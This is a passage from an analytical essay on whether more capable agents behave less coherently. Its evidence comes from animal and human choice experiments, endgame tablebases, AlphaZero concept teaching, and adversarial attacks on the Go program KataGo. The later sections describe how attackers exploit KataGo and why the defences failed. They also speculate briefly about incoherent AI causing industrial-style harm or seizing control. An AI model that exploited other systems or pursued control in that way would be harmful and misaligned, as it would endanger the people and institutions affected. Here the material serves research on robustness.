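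This objection removes the assumption that simple minds are consistent by default, but it does not show that they are as inconsistent as complex ones. Showing that would require comparing the two under the same conditions. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) explains why this is difficult. An experimenter can tell people what the options are, but an animal has to learn about them through repeated exposure, which often changes its state. A difference between species might therefore come from the training rather than from their minds.

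### Optimisers among dynamical systems

Hägele and colleagues give a more general reason to doubt that capable AI systems will be coherent. They point out that a language model is a dynamical system, meaning that its state changes over time according to a rule, as a pendulum's does. The model's state changes as it produces text one piece after another. Before reinforcement learning, it is not an optimiser, which is a system that steers towards the best value of some quantity. Developers have to train it both to act as an optimiser and to pursue the aims they intend, and it isn't clear which of these trained properties will prove more robust.

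Stated mathematically, the argument is that systems that optimise one fixed quantity have "measure zero" among all dynamical systems. A random draw would almost never produce one, just as a random number between 0 and 1 is almost never exactly 0.5.

The same is true of nearly every useful trait, including the ability to translate French or play chess by the rules. One of the researchers has accepted this and replied that the point is that engineers nearly always have to work hard to give a system any such trait. That claim is reasonable but much weaker. Training searches for systems that fit the data rather than drawing them at random, so it can find one that is rare among all possible systems. For example, the line *y* = 2*x* + 1 has measure zero among all straight lines, yet anyone who fits a line to a few points lying on it will find it at once. A system that only comes close to optimising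 may also be coherent enough for most purposes, and such systems need not have measure zero. A random number between 0 and 1 has zero probability of being exactly 0.5, but a 2% chance of falling within 0.01 of it.

To extend the argument to an agent's range, consider an agent that faces 10 situations with two possible actions in each. It has 1,024 possible policies, and if only one of them serves a given goal best, a policy picked at random has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being that one. With 20 situations, the chance is 1 in 1,048,576. Training can correct the agent one situation at a time, however, so twice as many situations might take only about twice as many corrections. But a system with a wider range probably meets more situations that its training never covered, and nothing has pushed its behaviour in those situations to agree with its behaviour elsewhere.

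### Pressures towards coherence

Inconsistency also has disadvantages, which give agents and their makers reasons to remove it. Grace argues from this that incoherence creates a force towards coherence. For example, someone who keeps paying to swap tea, juice and coffee in a circle will want to stop once he notices that he is losing money.

Whether an agent removes an incoherence depends largely on whether the agent notices it. Kukla observes in *Criteria of Rationality and the Problem of Logical Sloth* that rationality demands at least that we remove incoherence when we become aware of it, but that this minimal demand gives no grounds for condemning someone who refuses to look. When looking takes a lot of effort, refusing may even be sensible. Noticing an incoherence is not always enough to remove it, as the example of John's cigarettes shows.

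Selection can make an agent more consistent even if the agent never notices its own inconsistencies. Developers train AI systems to get things done, and customers prefer the ones that succeed. One reader of Sohl-Dickstein's post argued that less coherent systems will struggle to compete in the marketplace, and possibly in training too. This pressure should be strongest where an inconsistency worsens a result that the developer measures, and it does little to remove a contradiction between two answers that nobody compares.

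An agent can also become more consistent over time if it keeps checking its beliefs against each other. At 100,000 comparisons a day, the agent with 1,000 beliefs checks every pair in five days. The agent with 10,000 beliefs and ten times the budget needs fifty days, provided it learns nothing new in the meantime.

An agent that keeps learning has to compare each new belief with all its old ones. The smaller agent can check about 100 new beliefs a day, at about 1,000 comparisons each. The larger agent can make ten times as many comparisons, but each new belief takes about 10,000, so it can also check only about 100 a day. If its greater range leads it to form 1,000 new beliefs a day, its backlog of unchecked beliefs will grow every day, even as it clears up the contradictions in what it learned long ago.

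Such an agent would look more consistent or less depending on what we asked it. A mathematician no longer contradicts herself about fractions, but her hunches about unsolved problems may conflict badly, and a schoolchild has no hunches about those problems at all. A test with fixed, easy questions would record her progress, while a test at the edge of her knowledge would record disorder. (The pattern that Hägele and colleagues found in one family of language models was roughly like this, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.)

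### Why less coherence need not mean less effect

Even if inconsistency does grow with capability, the agent may still become more effective. Sohl-Dickstein's rule of thumb, which multiplies total capability by the fraction that the agent applies coherently, makes this easy to see:

| | Total capability | Coherent fraction | Effective capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent A | 10 | 0.8 | 8 |
| Agent B | 100 | 0.3 | 30 |

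Agent B is much less coherent than Agent A but nearly four times as effective. Its coherent fraction would have to fall to 0.08 for the two to be equally effective. In general, extra capability makes an agent more effective unless its coherence shrinks at least as fast as its capability grows. None of the arguments for the capability explanation shows that coherence shrinks that fast.

A developer who has to choose between these two agents will choose B, so selecting for results can favour the less coherent agent. But B would also gain more from becoming perfectly coherent, rising from 30 to 100, while A would rise only from 8 to 10. The less coherent an agent is, therefore, the more effort developers should put into making it coherent, unless they can get the same improvement with less effort by adding capability.

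A less coherent agent is not necessarily less dangerous. Sohl-Dickstein took his survey to suggest that a superhuman machine is unlikely to pursue a mistaken goal single-mindedly. One reader replied that an amoeba may well be more coherent than a person, but people kill amoebas whenever they pour bleach down a drain, usually without thinking about them. A vastly more powerful agent can harm others through accidents and side effects alone.

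The rule of thumb treats the 70 units that B does not apply coherently as if they had no effect, but effort that fails to serve an agent's aims can still cause harm. For example, a company whose departments work against one another can poison a river. Hägele and colleagues expect the failures of an inconsistent AI system to resemble industrial accidents, which would require different precautions than a machine with a settled plan would.

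For some dangers, though, the rule probably overstates what B can do. Seizing control of a government, for example, might require hundreds of steps that all serve the same end, and an agent that keeps undoing its own work might never finish, whatever its score. The rule's accuracy also depends on how total capability was measured. Most tests record what an agent achieves, which already reflects how coherently it works. If B's 100 came from such a test, multiplying it by 0.3 would count the incoherence twice.

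## Choice experiments with animals and people

Economists and biologists have measured consistency in experiments that fix the outcomes in advance, limit what the subject could be aiming at, and sometimes control the subject's state. Their results are better evidence than human judges' rankings, at least for consistency of preferences.

### A test with two budgets

A revealed-preference test checks whether a set of observed choices could all have come from maximising one utility function. Katzen, Chung and colleagues (2023), in *The nematode worm C. elegans chooses between bacterial foods*, explain it with a person who buys apples and oranges at different prices. Suppose a shopper has $8 to spend each day and buys the following:

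| Day | Price of an apple | Price of an orange | Basket |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | $1 | $2 | 2 apples, 3 oranges |
| Tuesday | $2 | $1 | 3 apples, 2 oranges |

Tuesday's basket would have cost only $7 at Monday's prices, so she could have bought it on Monday and added another apple. If more fruit is always better, she must prefer Monday's basket. But Monday's basket would also have cost only $7 at Tuesday's prices, so by the same reasoning she must prefer Tuesday's. No fixed utility function can rank each basket above the other.

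If she had bought 4 apples and 2 oranges on Monday, and 2 apples and 4 oranges on Tuesday, her choices would not have conflicted. Each basket would have cost $10 on the other day, so she would not have turned down a basket she could afford.

The full rule, the Generalized Axiom of Revealed Preference, also forbids conflicts that run through a chain of three or more baskets. The economist Sydney Afriat proved that if a finite set of choices obeys the rule, some utility function fits them all. Utility here may depend only on the amounts of fruit, which excludes the contrived utility functions that fit any behaviour.

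Afriat also proposed an efficiency index, which measures how far choices fall short of consistency. We multiply every budget by the same fraction and count a basket as one the shopper turned down only if she could have afforded it with the reduced budget. The index is the largest fraction at which no conflict remains. With $7 a day, our shopper could only just have afforded the other basket each time, so she might have been indifferent between the two. Her index is 7/8, or 0.875, and a perfectly consistent shopper's is 1. Since one fraction applies to all the budgets, the score depends only on the worst conflict, so one large mistake can lower it more than a small mistake every day.

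Passing the test means little if the budgets make it hard to fail. Ordinary shopping records have this weakness when prices barely change from one day to the next, because few purchases can then conflict. Experimenters can avoid the problem by choosing budgets that cross often.

### Starlings and the decoy effect

Many animal experiments test the simpler rule that adding a poor option, called a decoy, to a menu should not change the choice between the better ones. For example, someone who prefers soup to salad shouldn't switch to salad because stale bread is added to the menu. Under the strict version of the rule, a decoy must leave the ratio of soup orders to salad orders unchanged. Under a weaker version, called regularity, a decoy must not make anyone order either dish more often.

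Several studies had reported that animals break such rules. In *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice*, Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik tested whether hunger could explain this. They gave European starlings two main options, a larger amount of food after a longer delay and a smaller amount after a shorter one. Both gave half a unit of food per second of delay. Five units after ten seconds and two units after four seconds, for example, both give that rate. Two decoys each gave a quarter of a unit per second, one offering a lot of food after a long delay and the other a little food after a short delay.

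The birds also had to wait 60 seconds between feeding opportunities, which matters more than the delays. With this wait included, five units after ten seconds is 0.071 units per second, while two units after four seconds is 0.031. For the same reason, a bird that trained with the large, slow decoy ate more over a session than one that trained with the small, quick decoy, so it was less hungry when it chose between the main options. An experimenter who recorded only the options offered would see the bird's preference shift with the decoy, and might conclude that the decoy had distorted its judgement.

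The researchers separated the effect of hunger from that of the decoys by giving some birds extra food. Each *p* value below is the probability of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if there were no real effect.

| Were there decoys? | Did food intake differ between treatments? | Preference between the main options |
|---|---|---|
| No | Yes, because of extra food | Stronger for the larger amount when birds ate less (*p* < 0.01) |
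| Yes | Yes, because of the decoys | Same shift, just short of significance (*p* = 0.06) |
| Yes | No, extra food made it equal | No shift detected (*p* = 0.68) |

They then compared choices between the two main options with choices when a decoy was also available. In birds whose intake varied, choices appeared to violate both the strict rule (*p* = 0.039) and regularity (*p* = 0.049) when one treatment was compared with the other. Within a treatment, where the birds were equally well fed, the decoy made no detectable difference. The effect of hunger also built up during a session. Preference for the larger amount grew faster when the birds had the small decoy, but not when extra food had equalized their intake.

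Each group with decoys had only six birds, and some of the results were barely significant, so the experiment could have missed a small effect of the decoys themselves. But the pattern across the comparisons fits hunger much better than it fits distorted judgement.

The design is a good model for testing the observer explanation in other agents. Schuck-Paim and colleagues removed the suspected difference in state while keeping the decoys, and the apparent inconsistency disappeared. They also created the difference in state without any decoys, and the shift in preference came back. This second step keeps observers from excusing every inconsistency, because someone who blamed an inconsistency on the wind, for example, would have to show that changing the wind changes what the birds choose.

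Schuck-Paim and colleagues suggested that hunger might also explain some earlier results. In one experiment, some grey jays chose repeatedly between one raisin and three, while others chose between two single raisins. All of them then chose between one raisin just inside a tube and three raisins deeper in another, which were presumably riskier to reach. The jays that had seen only single raisins chose the three raisins more often, which the original experimenters interpreted as a bias. But those jays had collected about 25 raisins each and the others about 62, so they may have been hungrier and had more to gain from the extra food. This explanation is plausible, but nobody had tested it, and the researchers did not claim that differences in state explain every inconsistency in animals.

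Later work has made it harder to distinguish inconsistency from good sense. Trimmer (2013), in *Optimal behaviour can violate the principle of regularity*, used models of state-dependent behaviour to argue that an animal can break regularity while doing the best it can. *Irrational choice and the value of information* reports an apparently irrational preference in starlings for an option that gave them information about coming rewards. The birds had not misjudged the odds, since in direct choices between the signals they took the most promising one over signals of middling value in 83% to 89% of cases, and the least promising one in only 4% to 6%. The proposed explanation is that such information would be useful in the wild, where a bird can act on it. This is harder to test than an explanation based on hunger, because the starling's past environment is harder to manipulate.

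### Slime moulds and worms

The survey's raters judged simpler creatures to be more coherent. If they were right about consistency of preferences, the simplest creatures should do best on tests like these.

*Physarum polycephalum*, a slime mould, is a single large cell with no brain or neurons. In *Irrational decision-making in an amoeboid organism*, Latty and Beekman (2010) tested whether its preferences depend on what else is available. According to Scientific American's *Think you're sometimes irrational?*, starved slime moulds chose the better of two foods much more often when a third, still worse food was present, which is known as the decoy effect. When two options differ in only one respect, such as calorie content, temperature or light, the slime mould consistently picks the better one, according to *Thoughts from the forest floor*, a review of its abilities.

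Katzen and colleagues ran the full revealed-preference test on the nematode worm *C. elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They let each worm feed on two kinds of bacteria, one more nutritious than the other, and varied how abundant each kind was. Abundance took the place of price, since a worm that ate more of one food ate less of the other. The worms' choices were consistent with maximising utility, and a utility function that economists often use for human consumers fitted them well. The worms seem to make these choices mostly by bending their heads further towards the side where an attractive smell is getting stronger. An agent can therefore pass the test without reasoning or having anything that most people would call a goal.

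The same species, C. elegans, was less consistent in earlier experiments, noted by Katzen and colleagues, in which worms chose between smells. Their preferences were mostly transitive and mostly unchanged by a third option, but there were a considerable number of exceptions to both patterns. *Irrational behavior in C. elegans arises from asymmetric modulatory effects* traces such exceptions to the workings of single sensory neurons. A rater scoring the worm's coherence would first have to decide which of these experiments to count.

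Insects also make intransitive choices. *Contextuality in Collective Intelligence* describes such choices by wasps and by honeybees choosing among artificial flowers that varied in height and sweetness. The wasps initially judged food mainly by its quantity, but after some experience they judged it mainly by its location. Since the wasps had learned something in between, this could be another change of state that an observer might mistake for inconsistency.

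These results support Zilhão's doubt that simple creatures are consistent by default, but nobody has given the slime mould, the worm and the starling the same test.

### Single ants and their colonies

Ants allow a fairer comparison because a lone ant and a whole colony can both choose a nest. Edwards and Pratt, and later Sasaki and Pratt, studied how consistent these choices are in *Temnothorax* ants. *Transients as the Basis for Information Flow in Complex Adaptive Systems* reports their finding that individual workers were subject to the decoy effect but their colonies were not, even with the same nests and decoys.

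*Nest attributes influence choice accuracy, but not decision latency in acorn ants* lists several other differences between colonies and individual ants found in earlier experiments. Individual ants choose badly when they have too many options, but colonies do not. Colonies did better than individuals on a difficult perceptual task but worse on an easy one. When the two candidate nests are similar rather than different, a lone ant takes longer to move and a colony takes less time.

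The lone ant's hesitation fits the idea that it compares the nests directly. Sasaki, Pratt and Kacelnik (2018), in *Parallel vs. comparative evaluation of alternative options by colonies and individuals*, examined one such account, the Tug of War model, in which options compete and choosing between two takes longer than accepting one. A colony can compare nests even if no single ant does. *How collective comparisons emerge without individual comparisons of the options* describes a model in which each ant either rejects a nest and keeps searching or accepts it and recruits others. This simple rule reproduces the behaviour of real colonies.

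Suppose 100 ants have thresholds spread evenly from 1 to 100, and each accepts any nest whose quality meets its threshold. If all of them inspect two nests, one of quality 70 and one of quality 50, then 70 ants accept the first and 50 accept the second. Adding a decoy of quality 30 attracts 30 acceptances but doesn't change the other two totals, so the colony's order of preference stays the same. Yamamoto and Hasegawa (2017), in *Response threshold variance as a basis of collective rationality*, proposed a mechanism of this kind and found that workers of another ant species, *Myrmica kotokui*, do vary in their thresholds.

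The colony is therefore both the more capable agent and the more consistent one, at least when the task is hard. It also shows that a system can be consistent even when its parts are not. This counts against a simple version of the capability explanation, in which every additional part adds disorder. Consistency seems to depend on how the parts combine their judgements.

Not every group gets this benefit. *Collective Irrationality and Positive Feedback* notes that the ants' immunity holds only in some situations, and contrasts the ants with the slime mould, which also decides without central control. The paper focuses on positive feedback, in which support for an option attracts more support. This can help a group settle on a good option quickly, but it can also magnify an early lead that does not reflect the option's quality.

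Human organisations may have less chance than animal groups to learn good ways of combining judgements. *Decision Rules and Group Rationality* points out that animal groups get prompt and clear feedback on choices that affect their survival, whereas feedback for human groups is often late and ambiguous. An ant colony soon suffers if it picks a damp nest, but a company that picks a bad strategy may not find out for years, and its managers may then blame the market. So the ant results are weak evidence against the raters who ranked large organisations as incoherent.

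### Consistency and ability in people

Comparing members of one species avoids the need to compare tests across species. Choi, Kariv and colleagues (2013), in *Who Is (More) Rational?*, gave a revealed-preference test to 1,182 adults from a panel designed to represent the Dutch-speaking population of the Netherlands. In each of 25 rounds, the participant divided points between two accounts. The computer selected one account at random with equal odds, and only the points in that account counted. The exchange rate between the accounts changed from round to round, like the prices of the apples and oranges. Participants received €0.25 for each point that counted in one randomly chosen round.

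The average efficiency index was 0.881, so removing a typical person's conflicts would have required reducing budgets by about 12%. After adjusting for other characteristics, people in the highest education group scored 2.6 percentage points above those in the lowest, and people in the highest income group scored 3.3 points above those in the lowest. Those aged 65 and over scored about 5 points below those under 35. Together, the recorded characteristics accounted for only about 7% of the variation in scores.

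Education is a rough guide to ability, but 467 of the participants had also taken the Cognitive Reflection Test. Its three questions each have a tempting wrong answer. In one, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, the bat costs $1.00 more than the ball, and the participant has to work out the price of the ball. Many people answer 10 cents, but the right answer is 5 cents. Scores on this test had a correlation of 0.19 with the efficiency index. Choi and colleagues cite a study by Burks and colleagues that found a correlation of about 0.22 between IQ and a different measure of consistent choice. Both correlations are weak, and each explains about 4% to 5% of the variation in consistency.

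Consistency was also related to wealth. An increase of one standard deviation in the index of the person who handled a household's finances went with 15% to 19% more household wealth. The relation held after the researchers adjusted for income, education, attitudes to risk and conscientiousness. They interpret the index as a sign of a general ability to make good decisions, which would fit Sohl-Dickstein's suggestion that an agent achieves more when it applies its capability coherently. But the study did not test whether changing people's consistency changes their wealth, and wealthier people may just have had more practice at weighing financial options.

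A high consistency score does not always indicate good decisions. Someone who puts every point in the same account in every round is perfectly consistent, even though points in that account are often the more expensive ones. Only 29 participants did this almost every time. The two accounts were equally likely to pay out, so a sensible person should treat them alike. To detect people who did not, the researchers swapped the accounts in a copy of each person's choices and tested the original and the copy together. The average score fell from 0.881 to 0.733. Choi and colleagues also note that people may adopt a simple rule to cope with a complex problem, and so appear consistent without choosing what they prefer. Any agent with a small repertoire of behaviours, including a worm, could appear consistent for a similar reason.

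### Biases that ability does not reduce

Other research finds almost no link between ability and consistency. Stanovich and West (2008), in *On the Relative Independence of Thinking Biases and Cognitive Ability*, reported seven studies in which many well-known biases were uncorrelated with cognitive ability. These included framing effects, in which the wording of a choice changes the answer; the conjunction effect, in which people judge "Republican lawyer" more likely than "lawyer"; and certainty effects that violate the axioms of expected utility. In a further experiment, however, more able people did avoid some biases.

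The experiments' designs may explain much of the difference from the Dutch results. In his summary for the British Psychological Society, Stanovich specifies that several of these biases are quite independent of intelligence in between-subjects designs, in which each person sees only one version of a problem. Suppose one group reads that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation, and another reads that 10 of 100 die. Nobody reads both descriptions, so nobody can notice that they are equivalent and correct an inconsistent answer. In the Dutch experiment, each person made all 25 choices. Ability may help people mainly when they can see that their answers ought to agree, as the arguments about noticing and removing conflicts would predict.

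Many of these studies also used university students, whose narrow range of ability tends to make correlations smaller. *Understanding the relationship between rationality and intelligence* (Burgoyne et al., 2021) cites several studies in which tests of rational thinking correlated positively with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems by reasoning. The disagreement is therefore over whether ability makes people somewhat more consistent or makes little difference, and neither answer fits the claim that it makes them less consistent.

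### How the measurements compare with the rankings

The experiments do not reproduce the negative relation between intelligence and coherence that the survey found. In people, the measured relation is weakly positive or close to zero. Ant colonies, which are usually more capable than single ants, are also more consistent. There is no clear trend across species, since a decoy option changed the slime mould's choices but apparently not those of well-fed starlings.

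These results give some support to the observer explanation, especially since the starlings' inconsistency disappeared when the experimenters took account of hunger. But nobody asked the raters about decoys or budgets, and they may have been judging something these tests do not measure. For example, a person who keeps breaking her resolutions could still be perfectly consistent in dividing points between two accounts.

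The species are also harder to compare than a list of results suggests, because their tasks differed. The worms ate bacteria, the ants inspected nests and the Dutch adults divided points on a screen, so a worm that passes its test is not necessarily more consistent than a person who scores 0.88 on another. Even two scores on the same index are not directly comparable if one subject faced more budgets, because each extra choice can conflict with the others. In an earlier experiment with 50 rounds, students and staff at Berkeley averaged 0.954, higher than the Dutch average despite the stricter test, but they worked in a laboratory and the Dutch adults worked at home.

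The narrowness of the tasks is a more serious problem for using these results against the capability explanation. That explanation depends on how varied an agent's behavior is, and experiments with two goods exclude most of that variety by design. A better test would have the same people trade money against risk, delay and benefits to others, then check whether one set of values could account for all their choices.

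The Dutch panel provides only a hint about what such a test might find. Of the participants, 624 had also taken part in a different experiment on risky choices, which estimated how often each person chose at random. The correlation between consistency in the two experiments was just 0.18, so people who were consistent in one were only slightly more likely to be consistent in the other, even though both were about money and risk. The correlation does not show whether people's choices in one experiment conflicted with their choices in the other.

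## Chess and Go, where strange moves can be checked

Choice experiments can show whether an agent's choices are consistent, but they seldom show whether an odd-looking choice was good. In chess and Go, it is often possible to check whether a move that an expert finds senseless was good, because both players are trying to win and everyone agrees on who has won. In some chess positions, computers have also worked out the best move with certainty.

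### Working backwards from checkmate

An endgame tablebase covers every position that can arise with a particular small set of chess pieces. For each position it records the result of perfect play and, if one side can win, how many moves the win takes. A computer builds it backwards from the end of the game. To find White's wins, it goes through these steps:

1. List every legal position and mark those where White has checkmated Black.
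2. Mark every position where White can move to one already marked.
3. Mark every position where Black is to move and all of Black's moves lead to marked positions.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until no new positions turn up.

Let *d* be the number of moves White needs to mate. When it is White's turn, *d* is 1 plus the smallest *d* that White can reach. When it is Black's turn, *d* is the largest *d* that Black can reach. For example, if White can choose between a position with *d* = 4, one with *d* = 9 and a draw, White needs 5 moves to win. A program that uses the tablebase needs no plan, because it can look up the result of every legal move and play the one with the smallest *d*.

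Ken Thompson, a computer scientist who helped create the Unix operating system, built an early database of this kind for king and queen against king and rook. It held about 1.9 million positions, according to ChessBase's *Perfect endgame play*. The side with the queen nearly always wins, in at most 31 moves. (ChessBase gives 61, which is equivalent if it counts both players' moves.) Strong players thought the ending was easy. According to ChessBase's *How God plays chess*, several of them said so at a tournament in New Jersey and then repeatedly failed to beat the computer's defence.

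The best-known player baffled by this defence was Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, who bet $100 in 1978 that he could win the rook from Thompson's machine Belle. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and Browne lost the bet because Belle held out that long, as Rubery recounts in *MARK RUBERY CHESS*. Browne studied the defence before a rematch and won the rook on the fiftieth move. According to DavidMMIX in *Browne v Belle*, he did it by repeatedly creating positions in which any move Belle made would leave it worse off.

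The longest wins are much harder to follow. *Multilinear Algebra and Chess Endgames* (Stiller, 1996) reported one in which White, with a rook and a knight against two knights, needs a record 243 moves just to win a piece. Checkmate takes 262 moves against the best defence, and in most cases the slightest inaccuracy allows an immediate draw, according to ChessBase's *Just one of 17,823,400,766 positions* (2002). Frederic Friedel, who had watched players struggle with Thompson's first database, called the play of such programs "completely incomprehensible" in ChessBase's *Frederic's chess tales*.

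ChessBase's *8 piece endgame tablebases first findings and interview* notes that each extra piece has greatly lengthened the record for the longest forced win. With seven pieces, the record reached 549 moves. In another win of more than 500 moves, the white king visits 52 of the board's 64 squares, and the decisive position arises suddenly after move 508.

An expert watching such a game sees none of the usual signs of progress. Nobody captures anything for hundreds of moves, and the kings wander about. But someone with the tablebase open can see *d* fall by one each time White moves. The play is perfectly consistent and looks aimless only because the expert can't see *d*. This is a very clear case of the observer explanation, though the agent is unusual because it never has to work anything out for itself.

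Even when a program plays perfectly, an observer has to know its exact goal to judge its moves. Stiller's program looked for the shortest route to a winning capture, not to mate. In his 243-move win, White ends by taking a knight when a check would have led to mate one move sooner. The capture was the best move by the program's standard, though a chess teacher would mark it as a slip. Similarly, a program designed only to secure the best result can give away a rook in a drawn ending without making a mistake, if the position remains a draw.

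### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Nobody can build a tablebase for the whole of chess, so judging a strange move in the middle of a game takes another method. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) tested whether they could teach grandmasters the ideas behind AlphaZero moves that humans would not choose. AlphaZero is a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself and became much stronger than any human.

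The journal version, *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2025), describes one such move. White's queen and rooks are well placed to attack Black's exposed king, and most players would continue the attack with a rook capture on the king's side of the board. AlphaZero instead moves its queen back to the first row to regroup on the other side. This relieves the pressure on Black's king and gives Black time to respond, but it is the only plan that keeps White's advantage.

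To find the concepts behind moves like this, the researchers compared the line of play AlphaZero chose with lines it had considered and rated lower. AlphaZero's neural network represents each position as a long list of numbers, called activations. The researchers looked for weights that gave the chosen line a higher score than the rejected one at every step. Suppose the activations are (2, 1, 0) in the chosen line and (0, 1, 3) in the rejected one. The weights (1, 0, 0) then give scores of 2 and 0. Among the weights that worked, the researchers took those with the smallest total size. This tends to leave most weights at zero, so each concept depends on only a few activations.

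To test whether a candidate concept could be taught, the researchers showed another AI agent some positions that illustrated it and checked whether the agent then improved at similar positions. This removed 97.6% of the candidates. They then removed concepts that the network's activations in human games could explain about as well as its activations in AlphaZero's own games, which eliminated 27.1% of the remainder. Together, the two filters would leave about 175 of every 10,000 candidates.

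Four grandmasters, all of them current or former world champions, then took part. Each tried to solve some puzzles based on the concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. These are the percentages they got right, from the 2023 preprint:

| Grandmaster | Before teaching | After teaching |
|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 42 |
| Second | 33 | 58 |
| Third | 25 | 42 |
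| Fourth | 38 | 44 |

On average, scores rose from 24% to about 47%. There must have been few puzzles, since the percentages look like fractions of 12 or 16. If so, the fourth grandmaster improved by only one puzzle. The grandmasters did not learn one of the concepts. Answers were marked correct if they matched AlphaZero's move, which is very probably good but isn't confirmed by a tablebase. Some of the improvement could have come from realising that the puzzles called for unnatural moves. A fairer comparison would teach half the players one concept and half another, then test everyone on both.

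The results still suggest that these moves followed a pattern, because the grandmasters had to find moves in positions they had not seen. If AlphaZero had chosen its strange moves haphazardly, studying some of them would not have helped anyone find the others. Teaching can therefore test the observer explanation. A judge who calls some behaviour disorderly can study examples of it, then predict what the agent will do in new cases. If her predictions improve by more than practice alone would explain, the behaviour had an order that she had missed.

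Failing to learn is much weaker evidence. The concept that the grandmasters missed might need more examples or a better explanation. The 97.6% of candidates that the first filter removed may include real ideas that the other agent was too weak to use. The teaching may also have worked because AlphaZero is less alien than it seems. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* reports finding many human chess concepts in its network, even though it never saw a human game. Schut and colleagues suggest that the new concepts often combine familiar ones in unfamiliar ways, and that human players have stronger habits than AlphaZero does about which ideas belong in which positions. An agent that shared fewer of our concepts might be just as orderly but much harder to learn from.

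### A ring of stones that KataGo misjudges

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid. A player captures a group of enemy stones by occupying every empty point next to it, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained a program solely to beat KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. Their program played against a frozen copy of KataGo and could query that copy's network to predict its replies.

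The first attacker won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search, which means without looking ahead. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker had more points. The researchers then barred KataGo from passing early, and this attacker lost all 1,000 of its next games. Another attacker, trained against the protected version, exploited a more serious weakness by getting KataGo to form a large ring of stones and then capturing the whole ring. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at over 99% for most of the game, and often did not detect that it was losing until one move before the capture.

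Looking further ahead helped KataGo only to a limited extent:

| KataGo's search steps per move | Games played | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

With 4,096 steps, KataGo is already much stronger than the best human players. Ten million steps take more than an hour per move even on expensive home computers.

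The attacking program beats KataGo but loses to amateurs, even though KataGo beats professionals and professionals beat amateurs. This circle makes the result interesting, because losing to a better player would not be evidence about KataGo's consistency. As with a money pump, the loss follows from the victim's own choices, and people can see this without understanding those choices. Game theorists measure this weakness by exploitability, which is how much more the best possible opponent could gain than it would if both sides played perfectly. Perfect players who swap colours should each win half their games, so an attacker that wins 97.3% shows that KataGo's exploitability is at least 47.3 percentage points. The true figure may be higher, because there may be a better attack that nobody has found.

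People can use the trick too. One of the researchers, an expert Go player, studied the attacker's games and then beat a highly ranked KataGo bot more than 90% of the time without help from a computer. He also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage so large that a human professional who had it would almost never lose to anyone. Other players have since used the same approach against several other leading Go programs.

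This success complicates the teaching test. A person who has studied the attacker's games can predict where KataGo will go wrong, so its mistake has a pattern that people can learn, just as AlphaZero's queen move did. Behaviour with a learnable pattern isn't random, but it can still be self-defeating, so a judge also has to check whether it helps the agent win. AlphaZero's odd plans do help it win, as far as anyone can tell, but KataGo's mistake with rings does not.

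Judges who call KataGo's play self-defeating are therefore right, and knowing more about the program wouldn't change the score. But the failure only partly fits Sohl-Dickstein's theory. He predicted that very intelligent systems would fail erratically, whereas KataGo repeats the same kind of mistake. It also makes the mistake less often when it searches more, so adding one kind of capability reduced the problem. Wang and colleagues tried their attacks on earlier versions of KataGo too, but we can't tell from those comparisons whether stronger versions are easier to exploit, because different versions seem to have different weak spots. An attack that worked on the latest version did badly against a much earlier one, and an attack on the earlier one did badly against the latest.

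### Attempts to defend KataGo

Showing KataGo some rings did not remove the weakness, which suggests that the problem was more than a simple gap in its experience. Beginning in December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from positions in which the attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version using modest search. After further training, the attacker won 47% of its games against the same version with 4,096 steps of search.

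Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later versions of KataGo and tried two more. In one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. In the other, they replaced the type of neural network. KataGo's network builds up its view of the board from small neighbourhoods, and its developer had suspected that this made it bad at judging large groups. The researchers therefore trained a new program with a vision transformer, a design that can relate distant parts of the board directly. They trained fresh attackers against each defended program:

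| Defence | New attack | Defender's search steps | Won by the attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice from ring positions (December 2023 version) | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| Same version | Gift of two stones | 512 | 91% |
| Practice from more positions (May 2024 version) | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring, last attacker in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Ring, separately trained attacker | 512 | 81% |
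| Same program | Same attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences made attacks harder, as the drop from 81% to 4% suggests, but none of them stopped every new attack. The attackers also took little computing power to train. The one that won 81% of its games used less than 5% of what had gone into the program it beat.

The rings in these attacks differed in size and in the stones inside them. To a human player these differences are slight, and one ring is about as easy to handle as another. People can also explain the danger to a beginner in a few words. But KataGo learned to handle the rings it had practised on and then lost to the next variation. Humans find the variations similar only because of how they see the board, but KataGo's losses still count as failures because the rules of Go treat a captured ring the same way however a player sees it.

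The gift attack is even stranger. KataGo offers the attacker two stones as if it could then capture one back, but the recapture would repeat an earlier position, which the rules forbid. The attacker uses the delay to revive a group that had seemed dead. KataGo had trained under this rule, and its network receives a signal marking the forbidden moves. Even without the rule, the gift would not have helped KataGo. As with Smith and his match at the petrol tank, the relevant information was available but had no effect when it mattered.

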